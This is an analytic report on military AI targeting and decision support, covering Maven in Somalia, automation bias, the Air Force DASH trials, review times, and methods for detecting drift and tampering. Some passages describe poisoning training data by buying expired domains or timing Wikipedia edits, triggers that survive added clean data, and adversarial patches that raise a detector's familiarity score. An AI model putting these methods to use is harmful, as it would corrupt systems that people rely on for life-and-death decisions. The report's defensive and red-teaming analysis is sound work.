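Records of real strikes could in principle show whether human review prevents harm when an army introduces AI. In November 2026, Airwars published Shabibi's analysis of alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts.

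| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. With so few strikes, a difference that large would appear in roughly one of every four or five such comparisons even if the underlying risk had not changed.

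Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since it was partly meant to find more targets faster. But the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without Maven.

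The reported rule change came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes months under both the strict and the loose rules, which makes it even harder to separate the causes. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

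Shabibi also writes that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That criticism is fair, but the same data cannot rule out the claim, because the looser rules might have led to even more deaths without Maven. The counts also don't include what Maven recommended or what analysts rejected, so they can't show how often anyone noticed a mistake.

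### When people reject good advice

In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of people rejecting a correct output rather than accepting a wrong one. They say the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Stress might explain the mistake just as well as distrust of the system does.

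A few conspicuous errors can make people hesitate to use an AI system on later tasks, according to research reviewed by Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) in *Position*. They argue that this limits attackers, because a system that people ignore can no longer mislead them. An attacker would therefore do better to wait until a run of good advice has made users careless, and then cause one serious error. In the paper's simulations, more frequent attacks were not necessarily more effective. The simulated users followed a model of trust that the researchers designed, so the results illustrate the argument but don't test it on people.

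An enemy may also want analysts to ignore the system. Suppose the system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and analysts working without it are wrong in 250. If an enemy uses cheap decoys to cause 20 obvious mistakes, and the analysts lose trust in the system and switch it off, they will make 150 more errors in the next 1,000 cases than they would have made with it, far more than the 20 the decoys caused.

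Distrust is reasonable, though, if the errors mean that the system no longer works. For example, a system might be right 90 percent of the time normally but only 50 percent when an enemy has compromised it, and staff might initially put the chance of compromise at 5 percent. Three errors in ten recommendations should raise that estimate to only about 10 percent, because a sound system will sometimes make three errors by chance. Five errors in ten should raise it to about 90 percent. Staff are therefore probably overreacting if they abandon the system after three errors, but probably showing automation bias if they still trust it after five.

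Some distrust is unrelated to past errors. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, found that participants often questioned whether a robot adviser could understand morality, even when they agreed with its advice. One called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". Such statements are weak evidence of what people would do under pressure. They also aren't algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because nobody had shown that the robot's moral judgment was better than the participants'.

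### What training and displayed uncertainty change

None of the three main experiments randomly assigned people to training, so they can't establish that it works. The cadets' results are encouraging but have other possible explanations, and people who already know a lot about AI may differ from others in many other ways. The Patriot case shows that the content of training matters, because crews who practiced mostly against ballistic missiles were less prepared to recognize that a supposed missile was a friendly jet.

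The evidence on the effect of describing an adviser as reliable is stronger, because the researchers varied the description at random. They told some respondents that the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was still being tested. In the full nine-country sample, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than 2 percentage points. The description made almost no difference to the young public group, but cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether human or AI, was described as well tested.

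The cadets in the experiment responded to a description that they couldn't check and that had no connection to the quality of the advice, which was random in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see this response as a sign that cadets match their trust to a system's quality. Trusting the description would serve cadets well if it reported honest test results, but badly with a system like the experimental Air Force target recognizer, whose stated confidence far exceeded its accuracy.

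General warnings seem to have little effect. The robot in the drone experiment told participants that it could be wrong, and most still followed it when it disagreed with them. A warning that applies equally to every recommendation doesn't help a reviewer decide which ones to reject.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced excessive trust, but the task was planning healthy meals. Participants in all three military experiments answered before seeing the advice, and many still gave up correct answers, so answering first is not enough on its own. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that the most effective designs make users verify the machine's output independently, and that explanations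 can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding.

More accurate systems may make it harder for people to stay vigilant. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose developers cut a system's errors from 100 to 20 per 1,000 recommendations, but reviewers relax and catch 40 percent of them instead of 80. Uncaught errors fall from 20 to 12, so the better system is still safer, but a fivefold reduction in its errors has reduced uncaught errors by less than half.

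## Do bad inputs cost the speed that AI was meant to bring?

Reviewers catch more errors when they have separate evidence and time to study it, but armed forces buy decision support systems largely to save time. Stanley (2026), testifying to a House committee in May as the Pentagon's AI chief, described analysts who had to swivel between eight disconnected screens. Replacing those screens with one need not weaken any check. But if the software's answers may be wrong, someone has to spend part of the saved time checking them. The time left depends on how often the answers are wrong and how long each check takes.

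### The DASH trials

The US Air Force ran three planning trials in Las Vegas in 2025 under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each trial, software teams built tools for one type of decision, and military staff tried them in simulated battles.

In the first trial, in April, American and Canadian air battle managers, who direct aircraft in combat, used software written by four companies and an Air Force team. It helped them decide which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to a unit or event, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that their average decision time fell sevenfold. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate similar to people's. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational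 Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* notes that the staff worked through one scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from practice.

In July, six companies and an Air Force team built AI tools to choose the best available weapon for destroying an identified target. Staff working without AI produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude, who gave reporters these times in September, said that not all of the AI's plans would work (Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025)). His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. An officer who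 didn't know the forecast, or didn't know how the weapon finds its target, could easily approve it.

The size of the speedup depends on how it is measured. By Claude's times, the AI delivered its batch of plans 120 times faster than the staff, and was 400 times faster per plan. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports a much lower figure, sixteen times, from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials. He didn't explain the figure, but it might include the time people took to read the options and choose one.

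Ohlund also said that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At two minutes per solution, one officer would need more than 200 hours to check either tool's output. The tools ranked their solutions, so nobody would have to check them all. But the ranking relies on the same data as the solutions, so the infrared weapon can still rank first if the data leaves out cloud.

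The third trial, in September, required fuller plans that accounted for routes, fuel, timing and risk. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, with staff from the United States, Canada and Britain. The AI tools needed less than a minute, and the best produced plans that were "viable and tactically valid" 97 percent of the time, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Staff without AI took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

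### Why the AI did better in the third trial

The July and September results measure different things. Claude described the July tools as a group, and Ohlund compared their errors with those of people. The only July percentage is for one company, whose recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time. A single fix to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. The 97 percent from September is the best tool's score, while the 48 percent seems to be for the staff as a whole.

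Picking the best of several scores makes a tool look better than it is. Suppose all seven teams' tools really produced workable plans 90 percent of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores would average about 97 percent through luck alone. Luck can't explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 percent, but the test was also hard on the staff. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organizers deliberately put staff under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). Staff forgot or misremembered parts of a roughly 20-page briefing. They would probably have done better on familiar problems.

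The AI also had unusually good inputs. The company behind the 97 percent score had standardized all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The AI's one-minute time does not include this work. In July, by contrast, a participating officer told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message, and took this as a sign that the Air Force should organize its data better. Organizers of the September trial also handled weather by hand, announcing events such as airfield closures, so there may have been few chances to repeat the infrared mistake.

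None of these accounts mentions outdated records or false reports among the inputs. The trials therefore measured how fast AI plans when the data is mostly right. They also covered only the drafting of courses of action, which is one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out. If every step took 19 minutes, cutting one to a minute would shorten the process by about 7 percent.

*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a 2026 trial that tested how well Air Force and Space Force battle management work together, but the 2025 series is still more useful for comparing planning times.

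### How long checking takes

The July times give a rough idea of how quickly checking uses up the AI's lead. Suppose a commander wants three workable plans. The staff need 16 minutes, and for now assume that their plans always work and need no check. The AI's drafting time is negligible, but an officer needs two minutes to check each of its plans. If a share *v* of the AI's plans work, the officer must check 3/*v* of them on average to find three, which takes

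2 × 3/*v* = 6/*v* minutes.

At 70 percent, the July company's rate, this is 8.6 minutes. At 50 percent it is 12 minutes, and at 30 percent it is 20 minutes. The AI route is slower than the staff when *v* is below 6/16, or about 38 percent.

Even instant drafting by the AI would save only eight seconds here, so the length of each check matters far more than drafting speed. If each check took five minutes and 20 seconds, the AI route would take 16 minutes even if every plan worked.

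Bad inputs lower the share of plans that work, and they can make each check longer, because a plan built on a false record may be consistent with everything else on the screen. Two minutes is enough time to compare a weapon with the weather forecast, but not to get a new picture of a building. If bad inputs cut the workable share from 70 to 35 percent, finding three plans takes 17 minutes instead of 8.6. It also takes 17 minutes if they instead double the length of each check. If they do both, it takes 34 minutes, more than twice as long as the staff take.

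### When staff plans also contain errors

Assuming that staff plans always work favors the staff, since fewer than half of their plans passed in September. Suppose an officer must also spend two minutes checking each staff plan. Staff produce three plans in 16 minutes, or 5.3 minutes each, so each plan takes 7.3 minutes with its check. If a share *u* of staff plans work, finding three that work takes 22/*u* minutes on average.

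If every staff plan works, the staff need 22 minutes to produce one that works, and the AI is faster as long as more than 27 percent of its plans work. If only 48 percent of staff plans work, the staff need 46 minutes, and the AI's break-even point falls to 13 percent. The 48 percent comes from a different, harder trial than the times, so this second comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage. It still shows that a tool that makes many errors can save time if the people it helps also make many.

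Bad inputs mislead staff too. If a false report halves the success rate of both, from 70 to 35 percent for the AI and from 48 to 24 percent for the staff, the AI route takes 17 minutes and the staff route 92. Both take twice as long as before, but the AI is still more than five times as fast. The AI would lose its lead only if bad inputs damaged its plans more than the staff's. That could happen if people notice problems while drafting. A planner who spends several minutes with a report may see that it is three years old, and that chance to notice is lost when software does the drafting.

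### Slower decisions or faster mistakes

People who suspect the inputs are bad can check more, which takes time. If they don't suspect a problem, or feel they can't wait, they will approve the error sooner than they would have in a slower process. The table shows both outcomes when only 35 percent of the AI's plans work, assuming a two-minute check never rejects a good plan.

| Quality of the check | Time to approve three plans | Approved plans that work |
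| --- | --- | --- |
| Catches every bad plan | 17 minutes | 100% |
| Catches 80% of bad plans | 12.5 minutes | 73% |
| No check | 8 seconds | 35% |

A commander who measured only the time to approval would conclude that the weaker the check, the better the system.

Most of the evidence that people slow down comes from cases where they expected errors or had just suffered from one. Claude concluded from the July trial that a person would have to confirm AI plans for the foreseeable future. Central Command added checks to Maven after the Minab strike. The War Zone reports a more extreme case from earlier tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him, and lost whatever time it would have saved. Blake, in *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority*, argues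 that without trustworthy data, decisions will be limited by the slower methods that AI was meant to replace. Blake works for a data security company and offers no measurements, but the argument fits these cases.

The evidence that people skip checks comes from the busiest periods of a war. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence because they were rushing at the start of the campaign. Noah Sylvia of the London think tank RUSI told The National (*AI at war in Iran*, 2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly. In GZERO Media (2026), Manson describes a process so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

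Both effects can occur in the same operation. The false report about the Chinese ship moved quickly up the chain of command, and officials examined the intelligence only once aircraft were in the air. The late check prevented a boarding, but the time and effort of preparing for it were lost.

### How much time did reviewers have?

*The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (Feldstein, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, makes the fullest argument that speed has weakened review. Feldstein accepts that some of the steps Maven removed were wasteful, such as copying target data between spreadsheets. Others, such as requiring a signature before a target moved to the next phase, existed to catch mistakes. He argues that an officer with about 70 seconds to decide will tend to approve, even when confidence in the target is low.

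The 70 seconds come from a goal that the Pentagon set in 2024, of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or "one decision every 72 seconds". A thousand decisions an hour is one every 3.6 seconds, so the two figures agree only if 20 people work in parallel and each makes a decision every 72 seconds. The goal is also much faster than the actual pace of the war. On the first day in Iran, US forces struck about 42 targets an hour. At that rate, 20 reviewers working without a break could have given each target 29 minutes of one person's time.

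That average proves little about any particular target. The number of reviewers in Iran is not public, they also had to review targets they rejected, and they may have spent hours on some entries and no time on others. But the average suggests that the strike rate alone did not force anyone to approve a target in 70 seconds. If reviewers had so little time, the staffing and the schedule probably contributed as much as the software.

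Feldstein also cites the Israeli use of Lavender in Gaza, where officers reportedly had as little as 20 seconds to authorize each target. This is better evidence of hurried review because it describes what people did rather than what planners hoped for. An officer can't order a new photograph or trace a phone's owner in 20 seconds, and so can only accept or reject what is already on the screen.

Witnesses gave similar warnings on September 16, 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives. They said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). An officer can approve a target in a second, but authenticating it means establishing that the information behind it is true. Faster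 software does little to shorten that process if the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

The hearing is weaker independent evidence than it might seem. The notice for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists Feldstein and four other witnesses, who came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, a governance institute and a university ethics center. It lists no serving officer or Pentagon official who could have said how long reviews took in Iran.

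On present evidence, bad inputs slow people down in trials and after a known failure, but lead to faster mistakes when a campaign is most intense. The evidence for faster mistakes depends heavily on Minab and on anonymous accounts from Gaza. Review times for a large sample of targets, including those that reviewers rejected, would be much better evidence.

### The cost of deciding late

A slow decision can also kill people. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports that AI cut the time needed to send threat intelligence to aircraft from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometers an hour would have covered 270 to 400 kilometers before the slower warning arrived, compared with about half a kilometer now. The crew might already have flown past a missile battery or been shot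 down by it. A false warning usually leads only to a detour, so it makes sense to send warnings before anyone has checked them thoroughly.

Attacks on moving targets are harder to judge, because good data goes stale during a delay. Suppose a system recommends striking 100 sheds, of which 70 hide a missile launcher and 30 are ordinary farm sheds. Launchers stay in one place for 30 minutes on average and leave at random times. A ten-minute check catches 24 of the 30 mistakes, but the chance that a launcher is still there after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/30), or 72 percent after ten.

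For example, an army might hit 70 launchers and 30 farm sheds if it strikes at once, but 50 launchers and 6 farm sheds if it checks first. The 20 launchers that left during the check may fire at a city the next day. Which option is better depends on what the launchers can do and who is in the sheds, but people who favor more checking should admit that it lets some launchers escape.

Delaying a strike to verify the target matters much less when the target is a building, since a school or a command post will be in the same place tomorrow. An army may need to strike many buildings at once to achieve surprise, but it can check them in the weeks before, so verification need not slow the attack on the day.

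Striking more targets sooner does not necessarily bring an army closer to winning. Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of US strikes in Iran without producing strategic success, and compares the target count to the counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam. Iran's continued attacks on US forces support this conclusion, though a slower campaign might have gone no better. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernize its testing and oversight, not remove them.

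When there really are only seconds to respond, as with an incoming missile, an army can make some decisions beforehand. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a commander who sets the area, the permitted types of target, the confidence threshold and the conditions for aborting before a mission starts. It argues that a final click by someone who has been awake for 18 hours and has no time to review the decision independently may become "a ritual". This criticism of last-second approval is fair, but limits set in advance also depend on the inputs. For example, a 90 percent confidence threshold would not have stopped the overconfident Air Force target recognizer.

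## Can drift or tampering be detected before it misleads a commander?

The limits a commander sets before a mission work only if the system's inputs stay sound during it, so someone has to monitor the inputs. The main official guide to doing this is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US civilian cybersecurity agency and similar agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers the data supply chain (the outside sources from which developers get their data), maliciously modified data, and drift. The NSA calls the guidance "critically relevant" to people who run military systems. It lists good practices but gives no measurements of how well they would work in a war.

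### Comparing new data with training data

The guidance recommends comparing the distribution of new data with that of the training data, but doesn't name a test. A common one is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one measured quantity at a time, such as the brightness of an image. Let F(*b*) be the share of training images darker than brightness *b*, and G(*b*) the same share among new images. The test finds the brightness at which the two shares differ most:

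D = max |F(*b*) − G(*b*)|.

Two samples from the same place also differ a little by chance. With *n* training images and *m* new ones, chance alone pushes D above

1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

about 5 percent of the time, so software can raise an alarm when D passes that limit.

Suppose an army trained a detector on 10,000 desert images and then receives 200 images of snow. For these sample sizes, the limit on D is about 0.10. If 80 percent of the desert images but only 45 percent of the snow images are darker than some level, D is at least 0.35, far above the limit. This is the fastest of the checks because nobody has to label the images. The formula assumes the images are independent, so 200 consecutive video frames of one road don't count as 200 images.

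The test can detect new terrain, a new sensor or a dirty lens, but it cannot detect concept drift. If an army starts moving shells in bakery vans, the pictures of vans stay the same and so does D. A few decoys also have little effect, because four among 200 images can change D by at most 0.02.

Label shift falls in between. When a brigade leaves a district, the detector's scores change but the brightness of the images doesn't. In the running example of 10,000 vehicles, the share that the detector flags falls from 6.4 to 2.9 percent when military vehicles become rare. The same test, run on the scores, would detect this drop after roughly 1,800 new vehicles. But the share also falls, to about 4 percent, if the enemy stays and hides half of its vehicles, so a commander can't tell from the alarm which of the two has happened.

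With more data, even small changes can trigger an alarm. With 100,000 images on each side of the comparison, the limit drops to 0.006, and flying drones at a different hour could be enough to exceed it. An army that tested 50 quantities every day at the 5 percent level would get two or three false alarms a day even if nothing had changed. The National Academies point out that an update to a sensor's software can also shift the data. Someone must then decide whether a real difference matters.

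The NSA also advises that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and that abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be tampering. This rule seems a poor guide in war. Drift can be sudden, as when snow falls overnight or a feed switches from miles to kilometers, which is one of the guidance's own examples of drift. An enemy can also tamper slowly, by moving a false ship position a few meters at a time or planting a few documents a week. Staff who followed the rule would mistake this for drift and might retrain the model on the enemy's data.

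### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A comparison of whole collections says little about a single strange image. The National Academies wrote in 2023 that AI models cannot robustly detect data unlike their training data and "do not know what they do not know". Developers can still add a separate check. In the earlier two-label example, a clear image (scores of 6.0 and 3.8) and one from an unfamiliar angle (1.2 and −1.0) got the same confidence because only the difference between the scores counted. One fix is to calculate a second number that keeps their size:

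familiarity = ln(e^*a* + e^*b*),

where *a* and *b* are the two raw scores. The clear image gets 6.1 and the unfamiliar one 1.3. If 95 percent of ordinary test images score above 4, the software can send anything below 4 to an analyst, whatever the stated confidence.

This helps with new sensors, angles and types of vehicle, provided that unfamiliar objects get low scores. Some won't, because the same model produces the scores and may strongly match an object it has never seen to a type it knows. An attacker who can design a patch to change a label can also design it to raise the familiarity score. A good wooden decoy of a launcher easily gets a high score because its builders made it look like a real one.

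The cutoff also produces many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 10,050 images are truly unfamiliar and the check flags 40 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 10,000 ordinary images, or 500, so the analyst receives 540 images, of which about 7 percent are unfamiliar.

### Letting the model abstain

Abstention means that the model gives no label when it is too unsure and passes the case to a person. If a wrong label does as much damage as *c* hours of lost work and a human review takes *r* hours, the model should abstain whenever its probability of being right is below

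1 − *r*/*c*.

If one mistake costs as much as 20 reviews, for instance, the cutoff is 95 percent.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 100 wrong, and 76 of those mistakes are among the 200 vehicles it labels with the lowest confidence scores. If it abstains on those 200, 24 mistakes remain among the other 800, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to 3 percent. Analysts then have to examine the 200 vehicles, and they may do no better than the model on some of them.

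Abstention requires good calibration, which tends to fail when conditions change. The overconfident Air Force target recognizer, for instance, would have kept answering even if it had been set to abstain below 85 percent confidence. Abstention therefore works best for problems the developers already knew about, such as fog that appeared in the test images. It doesn't catch stale records, because nothing in an old entry that reads "naval facility" would lower the program's confidence.

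A rising abstention rate is a useful alarm, and it can be measured without knowing what the vehicles actually are. But it also creates more work for analysts. If the rate rises from 20 to 60 percent and each abstention takes two minutes to review, the analysts' workload per thousand vehicles rises from just under 7 hours to 20. An enemy could deliberately raise the rate with paint and nets, and tired staff might lower the cutoff to clear the queue.

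If the software abstains by drawing no box around a vehicle it can't identify, the operator sees the same display as for an empty road. A box marked "unknown" avoids that.

### Tracking accuracy against confirmed outcomes

The most direct check is to count how often the system turns out to be right. This can catch a failure from any cause, including concept drift and old records, because nobody has to guess the cause beforehand. But it needs confirmed outcomes, cases where somebody has established what the target really was.

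The number required depends on the size of the drop. Let *p*₀ be the normal accuracy and *p*₁ the reduced accuracy that the army wants to detect. For a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real drop, the usual approximation is

*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]².

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 and 80 percent. For a fall from 90 to 80 percent, the square roots are 0.3 and 0.4, so

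*n* = [(0.494 + 0.337) / 0.1]² ≈ 69.

In 69 cases, a system that is still 90 percent accurate will make about 7 mistakes, and one that has dropped to 80 percent will make about 14, so the alarm threshold has to be somewhere in between. An alarm set at 12 mistakes sounds falsely 4 percent of the time and catches 75 percent of drops to 80 percent accuracy. Set at 11, it sounds falsely 8 percent of the time and catches 84 percent, so no threshold gives exactly 5 percent false alarms and 80 percent detection. A fall to 85 percent accuracy would take about 250 outcomes to detect, and a fall to 70 percent only about 20.

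If staff learn the truth about only one struck target in 100, an air force striking hundreds of targets a day will have struck 6,900 before staff have 69 outcomes. That is more than half the number of targets that US forces hit in the whole air campaign against Iran. A drop in accuracy from 90 to 80 percent at the start would add about 690 mistakes to those strikes.

Confirmation is slow because the evidence is behind enemy lines and the attack often destroys it. A satellite image can show that a shed has collapsed without showing whether a launcher was inside. Even a complete damage assessment may establish only that the bomb hit the intended building, as the bomb in Minab did. Survivors may know who was there, but the military may never speak to them or not believe them.

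The outcomes that armed forces do learn about are also a biased sample. They examine the sites they struck far more than the ones they rejected, and reviewers have already removed some of the mistakes before a strike. Suppose reviewers reject half of a system's wrong recommendations and 5 percent of its correct ones. If the system's accuracy drops from 90 to 80 percent, accuracy among struck targets drops only from about 94 to 88 percent. Careful review therefore makes the decline harder to detect, raising the number of outcomes needed from about 69 to 112.

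The count includes almost no missed targets. When snow hid tanks in the earlier example, precision fell only from 70 to 61 percent. Staff who looked only at flagged vehicles would need about 160 confirmed outcomes to notice that fall, and they still would not learn that the detector was missing four times as many vehicles as before.

An army can get better evidence by re-examining a random sample of all the sites the system examined, including rejected and unflagged ones. It can also fly its drones over its own vehicles, whose positions it knows, and learn the same day whether the system recognizes them. That would reveal errors caused by snow or a faulty camera, but not errors caused by enemy vehicles that look different. Neither method helps much with a system that scores people as suspected fighters, since a new photograph of a man's house seldom shows whether he is a fighter.

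### Expiry dates on records

A stored record can become wrong even when the incoming data doesn't change, so the simplest defense is to limit how long anyone may rely on it, based on how quickly the recorded fact changes. If 1 percent of buildings change use each year and an army wants 98 percent of its entries to be correct, entries should expire after two years. If a mobile launcher stays in place for 30 minutes on average, the chance that its recorded position is still correct falls to 98 percent after 36 seconds. Using the same limit for both would either make staff recheck buildings needlessly or leave launcher positions on the map long after they were useless.

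The two-year rule would also take a lot of work. A database of 10,000 buildings would need 5,000 checks a year, about 20 every working day.

In Minab, such a rule would have forced several checks between the building's conversion into a school and the strike. But staff reportedly reviewed the site several times without updating the entry, so a rule that lets an analyst renew an entry with a click might have changed nothing. The rule would have to require dated evidence of who currently uses the building.

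An expiry date also can't catch a change that happens the day after a check, or false information that an enemy planted this morning. Expiry has to remove the target from the list rather than display a warning, because commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings before Minab. But if many entries expire just before a war, planners must either do without those targets or rush the checks.

### Signed and traceable data

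Much of the NSA guidance is about proving that nobody has altered the data. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel changes the code. A digital signature ties that code to whoever approved the file. The guidance recommends signing the original data and every later revision, and keeping the history in a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. If a training database fails its signature check, developers should stop the training and audit it.

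These measures work well against one kind of poisoning. Some public image collections are only lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses belong to expired domains that anyone can buy. According to the guidance, an attacker could often buy enough of these domains to poison a collection for about $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60. If the list's publisher includes a hash of each original image, a developer can detect and discard every image the attacker substitutes.

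Hashes are less useful when there is no trusted original. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages at known times, so a vandal can make edits just before a snapshot. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. For text gathered from the open web, it suggests trusting a claim only if many sites carry it. An enemy could meet that standard by repeating the same material across many sites, as Russia's Pravda network does on about 150.

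The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that far more clean text did little to weaken their gibberish trigger, so extra clean data now looks like weak protection against a rare trigger.

A valid signature establishes who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. According to the guidance, this is also the case for content credentials, a type of signed label for media. The Minab entry would probably have passed every signature check, since there are no reports that anyone tampered with it. Signing ships' position reports would stop someone from inventing a tanker, because the fake ship would have no valid key. It would not have helped with the innocent ships near Hormuz, whose own equipment broadcast the false positions.

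If each document records its sources, an officer can see that four reports about a ship's cargo all go back to one chatbot answer, and count them as one source. A traceability system can also display the age of a record next to the recommendation that relies on it.

### Checks at every network boundary

Blake, the chief architect at Owl Cyber Defense, proposes in a Defense Daily commentary that the military validate data wherever it enters or leaves a system. This would be done with a cross domain solution, a type of device Owl sells that controls what passes between networks of different secrecy. The device would reject data in the wrong format or outside an accepted range, and log everything that passes.

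The proposal can be tried on bad inputs from earlier sections, along with two invented ones.

| Input | Result of a format and range check |
| --- | --- |
| A longitude of 412 degrees | Rejected |
| A cargo ship moving at 100 knots | Rejected, if the rules limit speed |
| A supertanker with no permanent identification number | Rejected, if the rules require one |
| The same tanker with a scrapped ship's number | Accepted |
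| A ship's position that is 20 kilometers off, with a normal speed | Accepted |
| A clear image of a wooden launcher | Accepted |
| The Minab entry, with correct coordinates and the label "naval facility" | Accepted |
| The false report on the Chinese ship, in the standard format | Accepted |

The problems in the first three rows are worth catching, and a computer can catch them instantly. The checks would also stop some mistakes that involve no enemy, such as the switch from miles to kilometers, if the new values fell outside the old range. Blake also rightly warns that without validation, an army that retrains a model to correct drift may use corrupted data. But plausible falsehoods and old records pass the checks, and those caused the worst failures in the Iran war.

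Blake wants to check the data's logic as well as its format, which could catch more problems. One rule could reject ships on dry land, and another could reject database entries more than two years old. The first requires an accurate map and the second is in effect an expiry date, so the protection would come mostly from facts and policies that someone has to supply, though the boundary is a convenient place to enforce them.

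Range checks can do harm if they silently discard surprising but true data. If the accepted missile speeds come from past wars and the enemy fires a faster missile, the check would remove the most important warning. Holding unusual data for a person to see would be safer than deleting it. Data within expected formats and values can also still bias recommendations, contrary to Blake's claim that such limits keep them unbiased. For example, training pictures that all show tanks from above can be correctly formatted and still produce a biased detector.

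### Attacking the system before the enemy does

Testers can also attack a system as an enemy would. DARPA has run two programs on this. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), aimed to build defenses that work against broad categories of attack, because most existing defenses stopped only the attack their designers had in mind. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the program also aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable and to test defenses in realistic scenarios.

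GARD's main public products are tools, including Armory, a virtual testbed in which researchers run defenses against known attacks and then change the scenario to see whether the results hold (DARPA, 2021). Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defenses. The program also published APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches, and practice material from Google on common approaches to defense.

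The Pentagon requested $10 million for DARPA's GARD program in fiscal 2024, the year it was due to end. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both stickers and noise patterns and had given some tools to the Pentagon's AI office (DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024)), but he gave no figures to support the claim about defenses. The tools make it easier for others to measure robustness, but their existence doesn't show that any fielded system is robust.

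DARPA seems to think the question is open. DARPA's *SABER*, the page for its second program, says that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to create a red team, a group that imitates an enemy, to attack AI systems under battlefield conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (March 2025) announced it as a 24-month program. The program's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, was particularly concerned about enemies who combine several methods of attack.

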